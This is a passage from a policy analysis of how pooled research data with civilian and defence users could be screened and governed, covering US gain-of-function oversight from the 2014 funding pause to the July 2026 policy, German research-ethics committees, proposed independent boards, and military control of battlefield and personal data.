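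COVID-19 showed the weakness of using a list. All 15 DURC agents came from a longer list of "select agents", whose possession and use the government regulates. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did not add the COVID-19 virus to that longer list during the pandemic. Listing it would have required laboratories to report every positive patient sample, and only registered laboratories with background-checked staff could have worked on treatments. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) explains that the law lets CDC waive such requirements in an emergency for at most 60 days, far shorter than the pandemic.

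In April 2021, an official at a research institution voluntarily told CDC about planned work that could have enhanced the COVID-19 virus. Seven months later, CDC added certain hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus to its list of select agents. In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted results from work with a hybrid of two COVID-19 strains, which the new entry did not cover.

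The first case became known because someone volunteered the information. The rule written for that case did not quite cover the second. Screening a pool's datasets by pathogen name would involve the same choice between missing a new virus and slowing work on the outbreak.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

"Gain-of-function" research changes an organism to give it a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, and the policy debate concerns the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding gain-of-function work that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. It did so partly because of the H5N1 dispute and partly because of unrelated accidents that summer, when CDC staff mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory and government researchers found forgotten vials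 of smallpox in a cold room.

NIH identified 21 affected projects or awards. Its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. An agency can announce such a pause quickly, without a committee judging each project, but someone still has to decide which projects it covers.

That decision caused a lasting dispute over an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics argued that the pause should have covered experiments that combined parts of different bat viruses. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiments had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that the project did not meet the criteria for the pause or for the review system that followed.

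Ordinary grant management did pick up a risk. NIH staff flagged the group's second-year progress report, which described successful hybrids of SARS-like viruses. They added a condition to the third-year award that required the work to stop if the altered viruses grew faster by a certain amount. The progress report gave staff a second chance to assess the work after its initial classification, but only because the researchers reported what they had done.

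During the pause, the advisory board studied which projects deserved extra scrutiny. In 2016, it recommended an additional review for research that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It also asked the government to consider overseeing such work regardless of who paid for it.

### The four projects that reached federal review

HHS ended the pause in December 2017 with a review system called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"). It covered pathogens that were likely to cause a pandemic and had been made more transmissible or virulent. The White House had recommended that federal departments set up such reviews, but only HHS did.

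Under P3CO, a funding agency decided whether it could "reasonably anticipate" that a project would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, it referred the proposal to a group of HHS officials. The group applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. It then advised the funding agency, which decided whether to fund the project.

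Only four projects reached the group. The outcomes below come from *Research Reviews*, the official record of ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinated the system.

| Referred | Project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes; funds released in 2019 |
| 2018 | Spread of bird flu among mammals | Acceptable with changes; funds released in 2019 |
| 2019 | Influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen part not funded; NIH funded the rest |
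| 2024 | Not public | No part funded |

The first two were projects that NIH's scientific reviewers had approved in 2013 and the 2014 pause had interrupted. The special review therefore came five years after the decision to fund the work. Only two new proposals reached the group while the system existed.

The review affected the four projects it covered. The panel asked for changes to two of them, and GAO found that NIAID had added terms to those awards consistent with the panel's advice, such as extra reporting. NIH didn't fund the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two. This official record contradicts the claim in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that the panel had let almost all of the projects proceed without any modification.

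The official accounts of the 2019 case disagree. ASPR records that the review committee found the enhanced-pathogen part unacceptable as proposed. GAO reported in 2023 that the committee had found the proposal acceptable with further safety measures, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods. Either way, NIH did not fund the enhanced-pathogen part, but it is unclear whether the committee or NIH stopped it. HHS did not publish the committee's assessments, so outsiders can't settle the question.

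GAO compared the system with five elements of effective oversight and found shortcomings in two: the ability to carry out reviews, and transparency. The first problem was the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which one expert told GAO could mean "more likely than not", while others might read it as near certainty. HHS and CDC officials agreed that it was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria clear, although NIAID had told staff in its own written guidance to refer doubtful cases.

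The restricted BDL tiers depend on the same phrase, so pool operators who adopt them should accompany it with a probability or worked examples.

HHS had good reason to keep the reviewers' names secret, because some staff had received threats over their supposed links to gain-of-function research. But it also kept their qualifications secret, which prevented GAO from judging whether the group had enough expertise. Publishing the panel's mix of skills would not have put anyone at risk. GAO's recommendations to define the phrase and to publish more about the reviews were still open in December 2025, almost three years after it made them.

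### What such a small number can show

It is reasonable to suspect that four referrals were too few, because the criterion was vague and the funding agency that wanted to support a project also decided whether to refer it. The advisory board shared this concern. In a January 2023 draft quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, it warned that requiring a pathogen to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could cause reviewers to overlook some research. The virus that causes COVID-19 did great damage despite its fairly low death rate.

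However, the number alone does not prove that anyone missed a case, because there may have been few proposals of the relevant kind. NIH's 200 to 300 projects a year are the wrong comparison because they include work on toxins and on pathogens that could never cause a pandemic, as well as experiments that do not enhance a pathogen.

Researchers may also have removed the risky parts before a referral. When NIAID's internal committee decided that a proposal needed the federal review, it gave the researchers options that included changing or dropping the work. A scientist facing a long review with an uncertain result might well have dropped it. That would be a success for the system if the work was too dangerous, but a loss if it was useful and safe. According to the Congressional Research Service, HHS did not publish how many projects, if any, researchers withdrew after a referral.

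Accidents are no better as a measure of the committees' performance. GAO's 2026 report found no source that definitively attributed an incident or outbreak to gain-of-function research of concern. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed knew of none. The eighth believed that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", while one of the seven thought a laboratory accident possible. The cause of the pandemic is still disputed, so nobody can confidently count it for or against the committees.

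Even an undisputed absence of accidents would reveal little, because the accidents in question are rare. Suppose that without any review, the chance of a serious accident is 1% a year, and that a good committee reduces it to 0.1%. The chance of ten years without an accident is then:

without review = 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

with review = 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99%

A decade without an incident is therefore likely in both cases, even though one is ten times as dangerous as the other. The percentages are invented, but any similarly rare event would present the same difficulty. Deliberate misuse is even harder to measure because an attacker might use a published result many years later.

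The downsides of review are also mostly invisible, because nobody knows what the work that NIH declined to fund would have discovered. Some of the experts GAO interviewed said this research helped produce vaccines and treatments, but as many disagreed, so the value of a lost experiment is uncertain too.

Operators of data pools can avoid part of this problem by recording what HHS did not publish. They could log every project considered for review, the reason for referring it or not, and any changes or withdrawals that followed. They could also occasionally have two panels judge the same case separately. If one panel puts a dataset in BDL-1 and the other in BDL-3, the operator learns that the criteria are vague without waiting for anything to go wrong.

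### The 2024 policy and its withdrawal

In May 2024, the White House science office combined the DURC and P3CO rules into one policy with two categories. Category 1 expanded DURC to cover every select agent instead of only 15. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and required a further review at department level. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

Five months after the policy's release, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, the kind of people who would have had to carry out the policy. Participants supported its aims but found the text long, repetitive and unclear about which research it covered. Funding agencies had not explained what inspections would involve or what a good risk plan looked like. One participant said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". The policy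 covered only federally funded work, and others worried that risky research would move to places where it did not apply.

The organisers invited the participants, and nobody had yet used the policy, so the workshop is evidence of confusion, not of failed reviews. But confusion matters when a system relies on local staff to identify which projects need review, because two universities could read the same definition in good faith and send different projects.

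The policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, one day before it was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days and a halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH suspended the affected projects that June. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Until then, the government had no finished procedure for deciding which projects fell under the funding halt, which covered a loosely defined type of research.

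### The July 2026 definition of dangerous research

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy and the earlier documents behind it. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes:

1. increasing the harm that a biological agent causes;
2. disrupting useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
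3. making the agent resistant to prevention or treatment, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the old DURC policies, but the list of 15 agents is gone. The definition now covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm, including disease in crops and livestock, so it applies to harmful new viruses that nobody has listed. It also covers a huge amount of ordinary microbiology, so a second condition limits it to research that can cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a large loss of agricultural trade.

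If a project seeks or achieves an outcome the policy covers, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, and the consequences could be serious enough, it can't receive federal money. If it "could potentially" produce such an outcome, it counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research and needs an independent review before funding. Experts should expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and the policy excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

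That is more guidance than P3CO gave, but the boundary between the two groups is still unclear. A project with a 10% chance of making a virus more transmissible has a non-trivial risk, but a reviewer could reasonably also call it substantial. The reviewer's classification determines whether the team faces a review or a ban. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) summarised reactions from scientists, including some supporters of tighter rules who feared that the vague wording would complicate matters.

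The policy also prohibits federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern", or with institutions or individuals of concern outside the United States. Riskier work in other countries with inadequate oversight needs a separate assessment.

### From a researcher's statement to a decision

Suppose a university virologist wants a federal grant to study how a virus adapts to a new host. Before applying, she must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. A designated contact at the university certifies that the application is accurate.

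If a researcher thinks her project may qualify, she and the university's institutional review entity write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. This committee needs at least five members who know enough biology to judge the work, and members must have no conflict of interest in the projects they review. The policy encourages universities to include local residents and biosafety committee members on the review committee.

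The funding agency then checks her answer and can identify a risk that she and the university missed. If it is considering funding the project, she and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to prevent the dangerous outcomes. A single independent, government-wide board reviews these and makes a recommendation, within 90 days of receiving them where practicable. The funding agency makes the final decision. If it funds the project, the university's committee checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. If the work unexpectedly begins to meet the definition of dangerous research, she must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours.

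Several of these steps address weaknesses in the earlier systems. Review comes before funding, one board serves all agencies, and the board must publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations. The agency must also send the researchers' statements to the board and the White House budget office, so it no longer holds the only record of projects it chose not to refer. A single board should also help with mixed pools, since the policy covers defence agencies and federal laboratories as well as health research.

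The funding applicant still makes the first judgement. The board is meant to include experts in fields such as microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and national security. Machine learning isn't on the list, although the board can add other fields. A board without machine learning expertise could judge whether an experiment is safe but miss what a model might learn from the measurements.

In emergencies and for research "critical to national security", the head of an agency can, after consulting White House officials, ask the board to finish its review within 30 days. A project qualifies only if its potential benefits exceed its potential risks, but the board's review is supposed to establish whether they do. Defence developers in a mixed pool might use this faster route more often than civilian ones, which would leave the board less time to review some of the most sensitive projects.

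### Audits and penalties

The independent board may audit up to 25% of negative attestations, the statements in which researchers say that their work does not qualify. That is a maximum, so the board could audit far fewer. Suppose agencies receive 10,000 negative attestations in a year and 20 are wrong. If the board audits the full quarter at random and recognises 80% of the mistakes it sees:

statements audited = 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500

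mistakes among them = 20 × 0.25 = 5

mistakes found = 5 × 0.80 = 4

The board would examine 2,500 statements to find four mistakes, and 16 would remain. The earlier HHS group completed four reviews in about seven years, so auditing on this scale would need a very different organisation. The board could find more mistakes by drawing more of its audits from high-risk fields, such as work on respiratory viruses, with a smaller random sample to find mistakes elsewhere.

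A researcher or institution that breaks the rules may lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science funding for up to five years. Combined with a one-in-four chance of an audit, these penalties should discourage deliberate lies. They will do less to prevent honest mistakes, because a scientist who is sure that her project is harmless doesn't expect to be penalised. The threat may also lead cautious universities to overload the board with harmless projects, whereas the likely error under P3CO was to refer too few.

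### Progress by December 2026

The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the independent board. The deadline was 18 October 2026 if counted from the policy's date, or 26 October if counted from its public release on 28 July. As of early December, ASPR had posted no reviews under the new policy. It described the board in the future tense, saying that a federally funded research centre would administer it to protect its independence and that details would follow.

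The policy sets two conflicting deadlines for agencies to issue guidance. One part gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027, and another gives them 120 days, until the second half of November 2026. NIH is working to the shorter deadline, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Universities have until January to form their committees and appoint their contacts. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of scientific societies, tells every institution with federal life-science funding to do so. But another passage in the policy requires a committee only where an institution proposes or supports research with dangerous potential.

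Flagged projects stay suspended until both the guidance and the review system are in place. The board did not appear to be operating, so those projects were probably still on hold in December. Some may have been waiting since mid-2025 for a review that is supposed to take 90 days.

NIH is also rewriting its general laboratory safety rules. In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending them from genetic engineering to all biological hazards and strengthening the role of universities' biosafety committees. The policy is separate, but many of the same people may serve on both kinds of committee, so universities could have to learn two new systems in the same year.

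### Computational and private research

The new policy largely leaves out purely computational research, the activity that matters most for a data pool. It does not prohibit such work, including developing models or using them to design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" takes part. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to use the results to make or modify a dangerous agent in the laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reported that the White House science office will convene agencies to follow developments where AI and biology meet. This monitoring may lead to rules later, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for reviewing training runs now.

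| Activity | Treatment under the policy |
|---|---|
| Federally funded laboratory work with a substantial risk of a listed outcome and serious consequences | No federal money |
| Federally funded laboratory work that could potentially have such an outcome | Needs independent review before funding |
| Federally funded training of a model on existing virus data in the United States | Not prohibited |
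| The same training in a country of concern | No federal money |
| Federally funded plans to make a dangerous virus that a model designed | Same rules as other laboratory work |
| Laboratory work at a company with no federal research funding | Outside the requirements, but the government encourages a similar review |

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A model can't infect anyone, and a rule that covered all computational biology would affect thousands of harmless projects. The laboratory step also gives reviewers a clear point at which to intervene, but only if the policy covers the person doing the laboratory work. If a federally funded team trains a model and releases its weights, someone with private money or in another country could do that work without asking the board.

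Under the exemption, the same training can also be acceptable or forbidden depending on where it takes place and who is involved, not on what the model learns. This resembles the export-control approach more than the BDL approach. A US university could train a model on a hazardous combination of datasets, while the policy would deny funding for a harmless crop model developed in a country of concern.

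The policy can still affect data at an earlier stage. Its definition of serious consequences includes "an information hazard", and a project's safety plan can contain rules on cybersecurity and sharing information. When a committee reviews an experiment that will produce sensitive measurements, it could decide in advance which tier the data belongs in and whether anyone may train models on it. The pool's operator would then receive the dataset with a reasoned classification and would not have to rely on the depositor's description. This would cover only new data from reviewed experiments. Old records, and combinations of datasets that no committee considered together, would arrive without such a classification.

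Privately funded research is the other large gap. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States takes place in the private sector. Most of that work is presumably harmless, and the select-agent rules cover some of the rest regardless of who funds it. White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens had private funding.

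Under the 2026 policy, a university that receives federal life-science money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work of concern once a year. A company with no federal money has no such duty, although ignoring the government's advice could affect its eligibility for funding or contracts later. The policy acknowledges that covering all private work would need a new law. Even without one, a pool's operator can make an equivalent review a condition of access for every user, however they are funded.

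### Germany's committees for security-relevant research

Germany's system covers more subjects but has less force. In 2014, the German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, asked research institutions to set up committees on the ethics of security-relevant research. These committees consider work from any field if it could be misused to cause serious harm. A computer scientist who wants to train a model can therefore bring a case, just as a virologist can, and the German system has no direct counterpart to the US policy's exemption for computational work.

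The two organisations also run a joint committee that advises local committees. More than 100 German institutions have set up a committee or named a contact person. That number measures how widely the system has spread, but not how many risky projects it has changed, so it is no better than the American figures as a guide to how much harm was prevented.

The German approach relies mainly on researchers and institutions to regulate themselves. Scientists may be more willing to ask colleagues for advice than a body that could cut off their funding for five years, and an early conversation can change an experiment while changes are still easy to make. But a researcher who doesn't recognise a risk, or prefers not to mention it, may never contact the committee. The American audits are meant to find such cases. Reviewers of a mixed pool could combine the two approaches by accepting questions from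 any field without penalty and checking a sample of the projects that nobody referred.

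## Who should decide when civilian and defence interests conflict

Research committees mostly weigh a project's benefits against its dangers. In a mixed pool, the same decision may also favour one group of users over another. An army may want to keep its thermal images secret so that its enemies can't learn what its sensors detect, while a fire service wants the same images to help find people in smoke. Both have good reasons, and a more accurate risk score would not settle the matter, so someone needs the final say.

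### Four possible decision-makers

| Who decides | Main incentive | Expertise | Access to secrets | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each data owner | Protect its own research, business or mission | Knows its dataset, but not the rest of the pool | Its own | Its employer, funders or customers |
| The agency that runs the pool | Show that people use the platform and get results | Knows the system and its users; uneven across fields | Often broad | Ministers and the legislature |
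| A defence ministry | Protect its forces and win wars | Strong on weapons, weaker on public health and privacy | Broadest for military data | Ministers and the legislature, often in secret |
| An independent board | Avoid blame for a disaster | Depends on who appoints the members | Only what clearances and agencies allow | Whoever appoints it, and the public if it gives reasons |

Genesis leaves much of the control with data owners. This lets them keep promises they made to the people who supplied the data, but they may also withhold data for commercial reasons. Canada's defence department and armed forces are moving away from this model. Their DND/CAF Data Governance Framework aims to replace the idea of units "owning" data with shared responsibility for it.

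The agency that runs the pool can see combinations of data that no single owner can. But it also needs the pool to succeed, which makes it harder to refuse an important partner. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the order founding Genesis gives specific tasks only to the Department of Energy. That department runs civilian science and builds nuclear weapons, so a dispute between civilian and defence interests would be partly internal to it.

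An independent board has neither problem, but it is biased towards refusing projects. The public would blame it for approving a project that led to an outbreak, but would rarely hear of a treatment that nobody developed because the board said no.

### The Pathogen Data Board

In February 2026, Pannu told Axios that no expert-backed guidance existed on which data poses meaningful risks, so some leading AI developers were guessing and voluntarily leaving out viral data. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create a Pathogen Data Board to write such guidance. Experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics would sit on the board and set rules specifying which new data needs controls.

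The first of the proposal's four principles is that rules should be clear enough for different institutions to treat similar cases alike. Scientists have little to argue about when a rule names a viral family and a number of measured variants, but they can debate for weeks whether data "might help cause a pandemic". Clear rules could settle which tier a dataset belongs in, but they would help less in deciding whether an army's need for the data outweighs a patient's objection, because that judgement has no measurable threshold.

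The second principle is that a neutral arbiter should decide. Bloomfield and colleagues want a body that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. They accept that self-regulation protects academic freedom and limits political interference, but think it gives too much authority to people who can't be objective about their own research. In a mixed pool, the arbiter would also have to be neutral between civilian and defence users. For example, a board of university biologists could be independent of NIH and still distrust requests from a weapons laboratory.

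Under the third principle, researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. The Environmental Protection Agency and the health department already offer such appeals. The proposal leaves open what happens if the board misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked board will release hazardous data by accident, but if it counts as refusal, the board can block a request by ignoring it. A reasonable compromise would be for a missed deadline to give researchers temporary access that the operator can later withdraw, inside a secure system, but never permission to download the data.

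The fourth principle is that the rules should cover all scientists, including privately funded ones. This is the main reason for involving Congress. If Congress doesn't act, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH write the first version of the rules, as it did for research on human subjects. NIH could act sooner, but its rules would mostly apply to the scientists it funds, and it would again be overseeing its own grantees.

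### The Texas A&M proposal

Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) propose a broader body in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership*, a white paper from a biosecurity centre at Texas A&M University. They count at least eight US programmes for biological safety and security, spread over four agencies and two departments. A single authority would take over most of this work, report to the President and be separate from every agency that funds, conducts or promotes life-science research. They model it on the regulation of aviation and nuclear power, where an accident is unlikely but could be very serious.

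The authority's own panel would review all research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, whoever paid for it. Research institutions would handle other dual-use reviews and send the authority their results, and it would overrule them only in extreme cases. Anyone the authority regulates could appeal to a review board that includes outside experts. The authority would treat most violations as a chance to fix a problem and reserve penalties for recklessness, deliberate wrongdoing or repeated failures. A semi-independent board would collect reports of accidents and near misses without punishing the people who report them.

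Part of the argument for independence is that funders may refer too few projects for review. In a survey cited by Snyder and colleagues, 53 of 368 biosafety and biosecurity professionals at federally funded institutions (14%) said their workplace did research that might produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Only four projects reached the health department's special review. The survey probably overstates how common such work is, because some respondents shared an employer and others may have misunderstood the definition. It is still some evidence that funders refer too few projects, but it can't show how many they missed.

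Snyder and colleagues also estimate how rare this research is. Even if 50 institutions each started one such project a year, the share of NIH's roughly 58,000 annual awards would be:

50 / 58,000 ≈ 0.09%

An authority could examine 50 projects closely, but a mixed pool might receive more than 1,000 data requests a year. An independent board would therefore have to leave routine requests to the pool's operator and take only disputes and the most sensitive cases.

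The white paper argues that strong regulation doesn't hold back science, citing Switzerland, Canada and the United Kingdom, which regulate strongly and match or exceed the United States in research productivity. This presumably means productivity relative to size, since the paper also reports that the United States produces more life-science publications than any other country. The comparison suggests that strict oversight and productive science can coexist, but not that oversight has no drawbacks. Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence about which safety requirements work, and that some of the researchers they consulted expected a new system to slow them down.

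### How both would handle classified data

Suppose a defence laboratory deposits classified measurements of how well a detector recognises different variants of a virus. The measurements are new pathogen data, so the Pathogen Data Board's rules would apply. But board members without security clearances couldn't read them, so they would have to rely on an unclassified description from the laboratory whose data they were judging.

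The proposal has no procedure for this, but adding one would be fairly easy. Bloomfield and colleagues already suggest that a smaller group of members could review the most worrying experiments, and a similar group could hold clearances. The group would also need someone who understands weapons and intelligence, which are not among the board's listed fields. Even then, the board would have no say over classified reactor data, missile measurements or drone footage.

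The Texas A&M authority would be a federal agency, so getting security clearances for its staff should be simpler. Its weakness is that it would report to the President, who also commands the armed forces and would settle any dispute between the authority and the Secretary of Defense about a dataset. Many people would consider that right because they believe an elected leader should make decisions about war. But the authority would still not be independent of the defence side, even though it would be independent of research funders.

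### The case for a defence ministry

In *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025) argue that defence organisations should control battlefield data. They compare such data to a private club's facilities. Many members can use the data without depleting it, but it loses value if an enemy gains access. The ministry would act as "club manager", deciding who may join and on what terms.

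Kot and colleagues are mainly concerned about private companies withholding data. For example, a drone's flight logs record what happens when an enemy jams its radio link, and developers can use them to build drones that cope better with jamming. The drone's manufacturer has a commercial reason to keep the logs from its competitors. Kot and colleagues quote the UK Ministry of Defence's complaint that much of its data is hard to obtain because suppliers and third parties hold it. A ministry that had the logs could share them with every approved contractor, including start-ups with no battlefield data of their own, and require all of them to test their products on the logs.

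Kot and colleagues reviewed published policies from NATO and from members of NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Only Germany, the UK and the US had policies that gave them some control over battlefield data. Only the US had a policy for using it to improve AI, and contractors' intellectual-property rights weakened that policy.

The proposal includes penalties for misuse, a body to check that data collection respects human rights, and arbitration for disputes. It also separates live tactical data from older, aggregated data useful for planning and for training AI. A mixed pool could use the same distinction, because a vehicle's current position needs more protection than thousands of old images with the locations removed.

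Ministry control makes sense for data the state collected in combat. But the arbitration covers conflicts over intellectual property, access terms and dependence on a supplier, so it is designed for members of the club. Hospitals, rescue charities and the civilians who appear in the footage would not be members. The proposal is also untested. Kot and colleagues based it on published policies, existing data systems and ethical principles, partly because much of the relevant evidence is classified.

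### Personal data and military targeting

Most proposals for screening data start with weapons that could kill thousands of people. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that this focus overlooks how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). This work covers finding and following people and objects, and selecting targets.

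Developers often train commercial foundation models on personal information scraped from the internet or bought from data brokers. That information can also help an army identify and track people. Limits on computing power don't address this risk, because a model doesn't need to be especially large to contain personal data. Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully address it either, because outsiders can extract some training data by querying a model. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude from this that governments should treat personal data as a proliferation risk, as they do chemical, biological and nuclear data.

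Khlaaf and colleagues cite three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, as a warning of what could follow. They say these systems contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza through unreliable use of personal data. None of the three is a foundation model.

The remedy has five parts:

1. Treat personal information in training data as a national-security risk.
2. Require military developers to trace the data and labour behind every AI system.
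3. Find out whether armed forces can build accurate and secure models without commercial ones.
4. Restrict the flow of personal data, and extend the restrictions to models trained on it.
5. Protect human rights, for example by limiting transfers of personal data to third parties for intelligence purposes.

Khlaaf and colleagues add that it may be necessary to keep both military AI and personal data separate from commercial foundation models altogether.

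The best reply is that they show the danger of personal data more convincingly than the danger of having it inside a commercial model. A targeting programme needs current records that it can link to a particular person, such as where a phone was this morning, and a language model trained last year is a poor source of these. Extraction can recover some training data, but not necessarily the records an attacker wants. Removing all personal information from commercial models would be difficult and make them less useful, and an army could still buy location data from a broker.

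Defenders of the focus on mass-casualty weapons can also argue that a pandemic could kill far more people than a targeting system, so it deserves attention even if it is unlikely. The biological risk has become less hypothetical since 2024. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons development. These cases involve real users, though they don't show that any of them was building a weapon.

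Other later evidence partly supports Khlaaf and colleagues. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that filtering data before training is usually harder to undo than protections added afterwards. This supports Khlaaf and colleagues' emphasis on data, although the paper's experiments concerned proteins, not people. Kot and colleagues also cite reports that companies had collected and sold location data that could reveal the movements of US military and intelligence personnel. Commercial personal data can therefore endanger soldiers as well as civilians, but in this case too the danger came from the records, not from a model.

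The US bulk-data rule would not stop an American targeting programme from using such records, because it exempts official government business.

The reply therefore weakens the case for removing personal data from every commercial model but strengthens the case for screening it in a shared pool. Personal data in a pool may be recent, accurate and easy to link, which makes it much more useful for targeting than the fragments in a chatbot.

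### What the military can learn from civilian data rules

CIGI's *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a think-tank paper by Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément, considers which civilian practices could work in military AI. The most useful one for a mixed pool is a list of questions about a dataset's history, including who collected it and why, how it has been processed, who has bought it, which laws apply and whether it has already been used to train a model. A depositor could answer these when offering the dataset, and the answers would help whoever later has to judge a new use.

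The paper gives the example of Google's image-recognition service, which in 2020 labelled a handheld thermometer a "gun" when a dark-skinned hand held it and an "electronic device" when a light-skinned hand did. This mistake is offensive in a photo app, but a targeting system that learned the same pattern from commercial data could mistake civilians for fighters.

Armed forces can't adopt every civilian practice. A doctor can explain a procedure to a patient and ask for consent, but an army can't tell everyone in a surveillance image about the operation or ask their permission. The CIGI paper therefore suggests adapting civilian rules. Armed forces would turn the rules into instructions for operations, privacy regulators would explain how civilian laws apply, and civil society groups would keep up public scrutiny.

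The paper interprets the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as allowing defence exceptions only case by case, when they are necessary and proportionate. Case-by-case review is poorly suited to training an AI system on millions of records. A defence ministry might dispute that interpretation, because the regulation's preamble places national-security activities outside its scope. The EU AI Act excludes military systems but applies when someone uses one for a civilian purpose, such as policing. The operator of a mixed pool would therefore need to know what a model will be used for as well as who trained it.

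### Openness and speed

The case for open science is that nobody can predict who will make good use of a dataset. Open data lets strangers find errors, repeat an analysis or answer a question the original team never considered. It also helps researchers who have no contacts on a committee. Bloomfield and colleagues begin with these benefits and advise governments to be wary of restrictions, partly to protect free expression. The case for openness is strongest for data that is easy to obtain elsewhere and weakest for rare, hazardous data.

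Defence developers have a different argument against slow review. An enemy can change its jamming method while a committee is still discussing last month's flight logs, and soldiers may die as a result. However, many of the delays that Kot and colleagues describe come from security rules within defence, so removing a civilian reviewer would not fix them. Staff often have to move classified files by hand because the systems aren't connected, and US officials may need separate permission from data owners and foreign disclosure officers before sharing with an ally.

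Outside review can be fast if the reviewer approves whole categories of requests in advance. A board could agree, for example, that any cleared contractor may train on jamming logs with the locations removed. The contractor would then get the next batch immediately, and the board would spend its time on unusual requests. The 2026 US research policy instead speeds up national-security review of individual cases.

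### Three requests

The likely answers below are judgements based on each decision-maker's incentives. The independent board in the table has authority over every kind of data, and its members hold security clearances. The Pathogen Data Board could consider only the first request.

| Request | Data owner | Pool agency | Defence ministry | Independent board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biodefence laboratory wants restricted pathogen data | Yes, unless it objects to military use | Yes, inside a secure system | Yes, and may classify the results | Yes, with limits on the model and a route to civilian vaccines |
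| A civilian drone company wants battlefield imagery | Probably no | Perhaps a reduced set | No, unless the army benefits | A reduced set, after the ministry identifies secrets |
| A targeting programme wants civilian location data | Depends on its promises and business | Yes, if the law allows it | Yes | No, or only for a narrow protective use |

Suppose the biodefence laboratory wants to train a model on how virus variants evade immunity, so that it can design vaccines for troops. All four decision-makers would probably approve, but they would attach different conditions, which would affect who benefits from the work. A university that owns the data might insist on publishing the results. The ministry might classify the finished model, which would prevent civilian vaccine developers from using it. An independent board could keep the weights inside a secure system and let approved civilian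 researchers query the model there.

A drone company that delivers medicines wants thermal images and flight logs from combat so its drones can fly safely despite signal interference. An army unit has little reason to help, and a contractor that holds the logs might see the company as a future competitor. The ministry is the best judge of whether an image reveals a secret, such as the range of a sensor. But if it also makes the final decision, it can withhold harmless data simply because sharing doesn't benefit the army. A board could ask the ministry to mark the sensitive parts, and the board could then decide whether to release the rest. The company might get old logs without coordinates, which could be enough for its purpose.

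A defence targeting programme might want phone-location records that a city collected to plan bus routes. The city might refuse because it promised passengers that it would use the data only for transport, while a data broker might be willing to sell similar records. The pool's agency would check whether the transfer was legal, and the ministry would consider whether the data helped its mission, but neither has a strong incentive to represent the passengers.

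The ministry has a serious counterargument. If location data showed that a building was full of families, a commander might decide not to attack it, so a board that refused every military use might lead to more civilian deaths. The board could allow developers to use the data to mark places to avoid and forbid them from using it to select people to attack. But the same model might be usable for both, and once it left the pool, the board could not see how it was being used. The board would have to keep the model inside the pool and release only maps of protected places, or refuse the request.

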